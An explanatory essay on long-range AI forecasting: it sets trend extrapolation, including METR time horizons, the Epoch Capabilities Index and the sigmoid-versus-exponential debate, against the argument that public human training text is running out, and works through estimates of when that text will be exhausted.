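# Forecasting AI a century ahead: trend extrapolation and the argument that training data is running out

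## The question and the terms it needs

Long-range forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate what machines will be able to do decades from now and how likely they are to overtake people. For forecasts a century ahead, they have little to go on except the progress so far and what they know of its causes, and they disagree about both. In the simplest version of the disagreement, one person notes that in the last several years computer programs went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to solving hard mathematics problems, extrapolates that trend, and expects AI to exceed people at nearly everything well before 2126. Another replies that these programs only absorb what humans have written, that the supply of human writing is nearly used up, and that the programs' abilities are therefore levelling off.

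One expert assessment contains both sides of the dispute. The One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), a Stanford project, convenes a panel every five years to assess the field, and its third report came out in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve takeaways. The first is that "scaling", which means building systems with ever more computing power and data, produced the chief advances of the past five years and is now running into limits on both. The last is that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace holds. These takeaways are compatible because progress can continue by other means when a method runs short of data or computing power. The panel expects this to happen, and *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a next phase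 of smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, also gave a talk that month. In the announcement, *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Stanford HAI promised an explanation of why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go.

### How a language model learns

The programs at issue are mostly language models. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about 0.8 of an English word, so a thousand-word article is roughly 1,250 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris". To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

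The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a computer runs through a very large body of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. This is why almost any writing can serve as training material, and why developers have wanted so much of it. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

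Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. For each prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, one hundredth gives 4.61, and certainty gives zero. The model's loss is the average of these values over text it has not seen, and lower is better. Loss on real text cannot reach zero, because no reader, however clever, could be sure of every next word.

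Developers train a language model to predict the next word, minimising a loss they do not much care about, so that it will develop abilities they do care about. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, made this point in the comments under *Five Worlds of AI*, his 2023 essay with Scott Aaronson. Being able to add helps a model predict the last line of a worked sum, and being able to do some physics helps it predict the end of a physics solution.

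Models have improved with more data and computing power because a model with more parameters can capture more patterns but needs more text to set those parameters well. A common rule is that doubling the parameters requires about twice as many tokens. Computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so doubling both takes about four times as much computation. As developers have scaled up models in this way, loss has fallen along a smooth curve, and researchers have fitted formulas to it called scaling laws. These laws describe patterns in measurements and have held over a wide range, which is a good reason to trust them slightly beyond that range but a weaker reason to trust them far beyond it.

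After pretraining, a model can be trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks, something scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more probable. Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, a model it released in January 2025. The developers gave hard problems to an existing model, V3, and trained it to do more of what it had just done when it got an answer right, and less when it got one wrong. The model's own output is the training material, so people have to supply only the problems and a way to check the answers. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), AI companies also had to go beyond next-token prediction to get reliable agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps.

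### Exponential, sigmoid, asymptote

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Training datasets for language models have grown this way, doubling about every eight months according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). A developer who starts with 10 trillion tokens and keeps to that pace needs 20 trillion after eight months, 80 trillion after two years, and about 33,000 times the original amount after ten years. The amount people write does not grow that fast, which is why pessimists expect training data to run out.

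A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential, grows fastest at its inflection point, and then flattens. Suppose a program can do 1% of the tasks in some collection, and the odds of its doing any given task double every year. Its yearly scores are then about 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84 and 91%. Anyone who sees only the first three or four scores will reasonably conclude that the score doubles every year, and will predict well over 100% seven years after the first score.

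The asymptote of such a curve is the level it approaches ever more slowly and does not cross. Suppose no model can get its loss below 1.7 on some body of text, and each tenfold increase in data halves the remaining distance. A model that starts at 2.7 goes to 2.2, then 1.95, then 1.825. It keeps improving, but each improvement takes ten times as much data as the one before, and it never reaches 1.7. An asymptote limits only what the curve measures. In the sigmoid example, the 100% ceiling comes from the collection of tasks, so a program that reaches it has finished the test but might still have plenty of room to improve at things the test leaves out.

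### Four claims that people run together

The pessimistic reply sounds like one argument, but it contains four claims:

- The public text runs out.
- Loss on text stops falling.
- Capability stops rising.
- AI never exceeds people.

Each lends some support to the next, and none of them implies it.

There is respectable evidence that training text is running out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that models would train on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) puts exhaustion at 2028, or as early as 2026 if developers train models on more text than their size calls for. Stanford HAI notes that some leading researchers say it has already happened and call it "peak data". Even if the text has run out, loss can still fall, because a developer can train a larger model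 on the same text, go through the text more than once, or remove junk and duplicates. Villalobos and colleagues did not conclude that progress would stop. They thought that text written by models, learning carried over from fields with more data, and methods that learn more from each token might all support further progress. How much these substitutes would help is an open empirical question, so a shortage of text does not by itself show that loss will stop falling.

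A model can improve even if its loss stops falling, because loss measures how well it predicts what people wrote, not whether it can find a correct proof or fix a broken program. The extra training that turned V3 into R1, for example, rewarded correct answers rather than the prediction of human text. A developer can also leave the parameters unchanged and let the model write out several thousand tokens of working before it answers, which lets it solve more problems at the same loss. Carlini wrote in March 2025 that only six months earlier people were describing language models as stuck at the level of GPT-4, and that RL had since moved them on. He also judged GPT-4.5, an expensive model from that spring, to be only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. Gains from pretraining were shrinking while RL was producing new ones, so an observer who tracked only pretraining would have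 reported a plateau.

Even if capability stops rising, AI could still exceed people, because capability might stop above the human level, or stop below it and start rising again later. The chess engine Stockfish would still beat every living player if it never improved again. Carlini describes an analogy that sceptics like, in which language models resemble hot air balloons. People trying to reach the moon switch from building taller towers to flying balloons, which go much higher but also never arrive. Carlini objects that physics explains why balloons fail, while no known law does the same for language models, though he suspects that *something* will get in the way and admits he has no idea what. Over a century, it also matters that people later reached the moon with rockets. A plateau from 2030 to 2045 would make most ten-year forecasts wrong, but it would leave eighty-one years before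 2126 for progress to resume.

AI could also fall short of people permanently even if plenty of training text remains unused, which optimists tend to forget. Carlini's example is the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958. Anyone extending that trend in the mid-1960s would have expected a moon base. Instead, the share halved within five years and never recovered, and nobody walked on the moon in the half century after 1972. Funding had fallen, although the physics of getting there had not changed. Even a complete refutation of the data argument would therefore remove only one of the reasons to expect AI to stall.

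### A level or a threshold

Forecasters can ask how capable AI will be in 2126 (a level question) or whether AI will do X before 2126 (a threshold question). A forecaster might make progress on either question over ten years, but only the threshold question is workable over a hundred.

Forecasting a level of AI requires a unit, and the units used for AI do not last. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reproduces a table from a 2016 business article on what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which within nine years were the abilities people cared about most. A forecaster who projected the table's contents in 2016 would have been measuring the wrong things. Benchmark scores are also poor units. They stop at 100%, and as Erdil points out, they do not rise linearly with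 time, so a linear projection from a score near zero can put success centuries away on a task that AI masters within a few years. Quantities without a ceiling are worse still, because extrapolating them for a century can give meaningless values. Datasets that doubled every eight months, for example, would grow by a factor of more than 10<sup>45</sup>.

A threshold forecast gives the probability that a named event will happen by a given date. Erdil's two examples show that this makes results comparable even when the methods have almost nothing in common. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, combined that with the growth in computer speed, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human level their field had covered in twenty years, extended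 their answers, and got a century or longer. Both results are dates for roughly the same event. A forecast over a century can also tolerate large errors in timing. If human-level AI arrived ninety years later than Kurzweil predicted, it would still arrive before 2126. Hanson's estimate falls near 2126 or later, so whether it implies a yes or a no depends on the details of his estimate.

A threshold forecast needs a clear definition, fixed in advance. Carlini quotes a prediction from the 1970s by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years off. The prediction was wrong, but it was clear enough for everyone to see that, which is a virtue in a forecast. Carlini asks for the same clarity from sceptics who believe in a fundamental limit. They should commit now to a specific line that, if a model crossed it, would make them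 say they had been wrong. Around 2021, Carlini held that training on next-token prediction would never yield coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs, and gave up that view when models produced them. A usable definition of "exceeds people at nearly everything", close to one Carlini offers, is that AI performs most or all economically useful cognitive tasks better than human experts do. This excludes physical work such as plumbing, and a forecaster who wants to include it should say so before giving a number.

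The pessimistic outcome is called "AI-Fizzle" in Aaronson and Barak's essay, which sketches five possible futures. In this one, AI progress stalls fairly soon, and AI still matters but disappoints. They compare it with nuclear power, whose seemingly limitless promise remained mostly unrealised decades later. They suggest two possible causes. The first is that politics might stop AI, as many would say happened with nuclear power. The second, the only one related to a shortage of text, is that the data and computing needed might rise so steeply with performance that a human remains the more reliable and energy-efficient choice for most jobs.

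AI-Fizzle describes AI's impact, so it isn't quite the same as the claim that AI never exceeds people. In "Futurama", another of the five worlds, AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did but remains a tool, superhuman only in some domains. So a person could expect AI not to fizzle and still doubt that it will surpass people at nearly everything. LessWrong, a discussion site with its own wiki, defines AI-Fizzle more strictly, as the futures in which transformative AI is *never* created, whereas Aaronson and Barak allowed that humanity could shift from one world to another over time.

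Attaching a date settles some of this. Metaculus, a site that collects probabilities from volunteer forecasters, set one in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which closes at the end of 2049. Its 245 forecasters gave 29.9% to Futurama, 26.3% to a dystopian version of the same technology and 18.3% to "Singularia", where AI improves itself without human help and treats people kindly. The remaining quarter or so went to all other outcomes, including AI-Fizzle. Even if the question resolves as AI-Fizzle, that would settle little about 2126, because AI that disappointed people until 2049 could still surpass them in 2060.

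## Measuring recent progress and choosing a curve

Extending the recent trend in AI requires choosing what to measure, and some measures determine the forecast in advance. The most common measure is a score out of 100 on a fixed set of tasks. Because no system can score above 100, a curve that flattens at the top is not evidence that capability has plateaued.

The benchmark introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) may soon provide an example. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent in the paper scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. The odds of success had risen 27-fold in thirteen months, from 1:39 to about 7:10. If they rose 27-fold again in each of the next two thirteen-month periods, the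 score would reach 95% and then 99.8%. The gains over the three periods would be 39, 54 and 5 percentage points, so progress measured by the score would appear to collapse in the last period, even though the odds had kept growing at the same rate.

Scores on older tests have already flattened. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Since 2024 every leading model has scored between 88% and 93%, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can't legitimately score much higher. Scores stayed flat during the period when developers began training models to reason with RL. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.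 But nobody can tell from the scores alone how much harder the new test is, so the two curves can't be combined into a longer one.

### How METR builds the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability as a length of time instead of a percentage. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and publishes current results on a dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

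METR starts by measuring how long its tasks take people. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which range from looking up a fact to a robot-control problem that takes about 30 hours. It pays professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's value instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

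METR then runs each AI model six times on every task, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which is a kind of sigmoid, separately for each model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *α* is the model's overall strength, and *β* is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The probability is 50% when the right-hand side equals zero, so the time horizon is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>. For example, a hypothetical model with *α* = 4.8 and *β* = 0.6, with time measured in minutes, has a horizon of 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 minutes. It has an 86% chance of success on a 32-minute task and a 14% chance on a 34-hour task. If the required success rate is 80%, the horizon drops to about 52 minutes.

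METR uses release dates only in the last step, when it plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line by regression. A straight line on that chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Because the dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, the method doesn't force the points into a line. Nguyen and Fithian criticise much else but accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

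A two-hour horizon on METR's chart refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. The model's own working time is usually much shorter and isn't counted. The model succeeds at about half of such tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people METR pays who have never seen the code before, so they reflect the speed of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the code would be faster.

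### The readings and how far to trust them

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days from 2019 onwards, every 130.8 days from 2023 onwards (95% interval 107 to 161 days), and every 88.6 days from 2024 onwards. The original tasks had given 165.3 days for the period since 2023. The estimate fell because METR changed the tasks, adding 73 and removing 15, and not because of new progress. The change lowered the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says the trend is sensitive to which tasks are in the suite.

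The highest readings are the least certain. To measure a model, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was short of them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result to eight hours or twenty. Only 31 tasks in the suite took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Longer tasks are also expensive to time. At METR's minimum of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to attempt one. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the dashboard, along with a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

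METR has since extended the suite with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the upper end of the chart now depends heavily on guesses about how long the tasks would take a person.

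ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend line, which sets the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler names one such error that METR's public data cannot rule out, namely that METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks. Estimated times for week-long tasks could have the same effect if the people making the estimates tend to guess too high or too low on long projects.

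A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relation from the data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the time horizon by ten. The leading models moved through that easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached 40. So some of the speed-up since 2023 probably happened because the range was easier. That doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the horizon then rose from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months over a harder range.

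Extending the line has worked tolerably well over a single year. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra extrapolated the trend since 2019 and got a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year, which she raised to 24 in case progress had sped up. By March she thought that was far too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she guessed over 100 hours. The November measurement of about 40 hours falls between her two forecasts, at the 80th percentile of the January one. An error of a factor of two in one year is respectable for such a crude method, but errors of that kind compound over longer forecasts.

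These measurements all come from tasks that a program can grade. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, the staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best model was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data released by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their own employees' work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which were both around ten or fifteen minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This matters more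 to a forecaster than a fixed ratio between the horizons, which would only delay the forecast by a few doublings. Four months is a short record, but if the pattern continues, the doubling time for ordinary work is much longer than the one on METR's chart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI avoided the ceiling at 100% in another way, by combining many capped tests into one uncapped scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item-response theory, the branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. A single fit estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, and the expected score is a sigmoid of the difference between them. Models that have scores on two benchmarks link those benchmarks. If a group of models gets 90% on MMLU and 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, the fit places the second test much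 higher on the scale. A new model can then have an index value that can be compared with GPT-3's even if nobody ran it on MMLU.

METR's horizon and Epoch's index come from the same family of methods, as Nguyen and Fithian explain, but METR ties its scale to how long tasks take humans. Epoch's index can cover so many benchmarks because it isn't tied to anything outside the tests. For the same reason, a point on the index has no specific meaning. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so nobody can use it to say that one model is twice as capable as another.

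In METR's logistic fit, the logarithm of the horizon is *α*/*β*, where *α* is an ability of roughly the kind that Epoch's index measures. If *α* rises by the same amount every year, the same models' progress is linear on an ability scale and exponential in hours. Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that saying AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" requires a scale on which each step always represents the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and that AI has no such scale. This objection applies equally to optimists and pessimists. It matters less for threshold forecasts, which need only a way to recognise the event when it happens.

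AI progress has sped up on most of the scales checked so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four metrics. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works well because answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have climbed the Capabilities Index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. However, a high position on the index doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

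### Exponential or sigmoid

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged the straight-line trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid to METR's original measurements for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR's 2025 paper had also considered a sigmoid, but put its inflection point far in the future. On Ge and colleagues' curve, growth began to slow on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

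They also proposed an explanation, a two-part model in which the horizon equals *γ*<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + *γ*<sub>2</sub> × reasoning). "Base" is what a model can do from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, "reasoning" is what training to reason step by step adds, and each follows its own sigmoid over time. In their fit to the data, base ability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, bigger models and more data drove the early growth until they became too expensive, and reasoning then took over in time to keep the line straight. This agrees with Carlini's observation that gains from pretraining were shrinking while RL produced new ones. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem for a simplified version, a product of several sigmoids spaced evenly in time. The product grows exponentially at first, slows as one component after another levels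 off, and goes flat after the last, so sustained exponential growth requires adding new components.

They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's measurements. Its square root, on the right, is roughly the size of a typical miss.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 |
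| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible curves) | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The comparison favors the sigmoid much less clearly than it appears to, because the errors are measured in minutes. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. A curve that put it at 200 seconds, 100 times too long, would add only about 11 to the sum of squared errors, while a curve that missed the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1 Codex Max by 10% would add 299. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine a fit in minutes. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. One could defend giving recent models more weight if the question is whether growth is slowing now. But METR's interval for Codex Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so there is very little support for a bend that depends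 on matching such readings to within five minutes.

The bottom row of the table gives another reason for doubt. The two-part model with exponentials includes METR's exponential as a special case, in which reasoning contributes nothing. Its best possible error can therefore be no worse than the exponential's 340, but the table lists 2,875. The gap comes from the fitting method rather than the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues fitted their two-part models to the pass-or-fail results and then scored them on error in minutes, which the fitting did not minimize.

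They acknowledge most of this in their list of limitations. They say that the comparison is not fair, that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that base and reasoning ability multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the existing forecasts are. The version that the machine-learning conference ICML accepted as a position paper has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract keeps the modest aim and adds a call for better ways to evaluate forecasts.

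METR rejects a logistic trend for a different reason. When only the left side of a sigmoid is visible, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of its asymptote. Well before its inflection point, a sigmoid with ceiling *L*, growth rate *k* and inflection date *d*<sub>0</sub> is approximately *L* × e<sup>*k*(*d* − *d*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>. Raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection point later by ln(10)/*k* leaves this expression unchanged. With a doubling time of 196.5 days, the shift is 653 days. A sigmoid that levels off at one working week therefore looks the same in the early data as one that levels off at ten working weeks and has its inflection point less than two years later. METR concludes that it should not fit a sigmoid until it sees some slowing. That is sensible for a chart, but for a forecast, the same algebra means that the early data cannot rule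 out a ceiling.

Newer models provided a test of the sigmoid. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which in this case was 6 June 2025. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July, so the ceiling was somewhere near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its dashboard in December 2025 but which was not among the 15 models, was already at 289 minutes, although its interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. That estimate used the revised tasks, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at a little over five hours, which is about the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 and less than half its central estimate. GPT-6 Astra's estimate of a working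 week is three times that of Opus 4.6.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander listed the paper first among famous cases in which someone saw a sigmoid too early. He grants that every exponential must flatten eventually, but he objects to people treating this as a reason to expect the flattening now. His criticism of the fitted curve is fair, and the curve failed within weeks. But it does not address the claim that the data could not distinguish an exponential from a sigmoid, which is what Ge and colleagues said they were trying to show.

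Their two-part model needs a separate check because it stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and levelled off only after that. By then both of its sigmoids were at or past their inflection points, so each could at most double and their product could grow less than fourfold. METR's original trend reaches about six hours in July 2026, so the model's ceiling is below about 24 hours. The November result of a working week is also above that ceiling. But METR had changed its tasks again by then and was using mostly estimated times, so the model's forecast was probably, but not certainly, too low.

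One can also err in the other direction with the same sort of data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded, in Mowshowitz's summary, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thought that AI's own contribution to research at Anthropic probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster still, the right curve is steeper than an exponential. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating this way gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Within ten months, serious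 people had fitted recent progress both with curves that levelled off at three hours and with curves that rose almost vertically.

### The doubling times over a century

Suppose a forecaster ignores all this and extends one of METR's doubling times for a century, or 36,525 days. A doubling time of 196.5 days gives 186 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>186</sup>, or about 10<sup>56</sup>. A doubling time of 130.8 days gives 279 doublings, or a factor of about 10<sup>84</sup>. The table lists these factors.

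| Doubling time | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (trend since 2019) | 3.6 | 630 | 390,000 | 10<sup>56</sup> |
| 130.8 days (trend since 2023) | 6.9 | 16,000 | 250 million | 10<sup>84</sup> |
| 88.6 days (trend since 2024) | 17 | 1.6 million | 2.6 trillion | 10<sup>124</sup> |

After one year, the growth predicted by the top two rows differs by a factor of about two, which is no more than the uncertainty in a single measurement. The difference grows to a factor of 25 after five years and 10<sup>28</sup> after a hundred. The 95% interval around the 130.8-day doubling time alone gives hundred-year growth factors from 10<sup>68</sup> to 10<sup>103</sup>. None of these factors gives a task length that corresponds to a real task. Starting from 40 hours, even the slowest trend reaches tasks that would take a person 4 × 10<sup>57</sup> hours, while the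 universe is about 10<sup>14</sup> hours old.

Cotra doubts that the time horizon means much beyond a few weeks of work, because very long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones. A horizon of a thousand years would not be a thousand times as impressive as a horizon of one year. Ten people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but teams do split projects that take several years. If that holds for AI as well, models that can reliably do 80-hour tasks, and can also divide up the work and keep good records, might manage projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long and difficult task.

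If the forecaster instead asks whether the horizon will reach some threshold by 2126, the choice of doubling time hardly matters. A working career is about 80,000 hours, 2,000 times the latest reading. The horizon would reach that length in 5.9 years on the slowest of the three trends and 2.7 years on the fastest. Even at a tenth of the slowest rate, it would take only 59 years. The answer depends on whether growth slows enough, and for long enough, to keep the horizon below the threshold, and a line fitted to readings from before a slowdown can't settle that. It can support a rough forecast for a year or two, perhaps a little longer.

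The forecaster therefore needs to know what has been driving the growth and whether it can continue. Alexander similarly asks anyone who predicts a ceiling either to explain the process that will produce it or to admit ignorance and fall back on a rule of thumb such as Lindy's law. People who think the training data is running out offer such an explanation, and forecasters can check much of it by counting words.

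## Estimating how much human text is left

The best-known estimate of the remaining text is in the 2024 version of the paper by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. They estimate how much text is on the public web, reduce that to the amount developers could usefully train on, and project when training datasets will reach that size. Their much-quoted answer is 2028. That date depends on a few rough inputs, and anyone can redo the calculation with different ones.

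### From web pages to tokens

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index. They picked 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each one occurs in a large sample of clean web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The 100 words gave a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A page holds about 7,000 bytes of text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so:

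250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that used a range for each input instead of multiplying single values.

Villalobos and colleagues judge that between 10% and 40% of that text is good enough to train on, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens. They then multiply by three to five, because a model can go through the same text several times and still learn from it. Using the geometric mean of each range (20% and 3.9) gives 510 × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens. That is roughly the stock at the point where their projected curves cross, though their summary gives a round 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion is the number of tokens a developer could usefully run through a model, counting repeats.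 The amount of distinct text is closer to 100 trillion.

### Working out the date

The largest training datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they reach 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, which is more than the usable stock. In general:

years left = ln(stock ÷ largest dataset) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

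With these inputs, the result is ln(30) ÷ ln(2.4), or 3.9 years. The table repeats the calculation, starting from mid-2024, for both ends of the 90% interval and for two other growth rates. The slower rate is about what the 2022 version of the paper found, and the faster one is Epoch AI's more recent estimate for language datasets.

| Usable stock (tokens) | Growth of 1.5× a year | Growth of 2.4× a year | Growth of 3.7× a year |
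|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 2030 | 2027 | 2026 |
| 300 trillion | 2032 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2035 | 2029 | 2028 |

A tenfold error in the estimated stock of text would move the date it runs out by less than three years, assuming the middle growth rate for training datasets. That growth rate affects the date more, and developers can change it at any time. New writing would delay the 2028 date by only four months if the text stock grows about 7% a year, as the 2022 version estimated.

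The 2026 to 2032 range from Villalobos and colleagues is an 80% interval around a median of 2028. Half of their projection extends the past growth of datasets, and the other half starts from computing power. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and the usual rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power is 20 tokens per parameter, so the best dataset size for *C* operations is √(20*C*/6) tokens. By this formula, 400 trillion tokens is the best dataset size for about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, roughly a thousand times as many as the largest training run in Epoch AI's list, which ends in August 2025.

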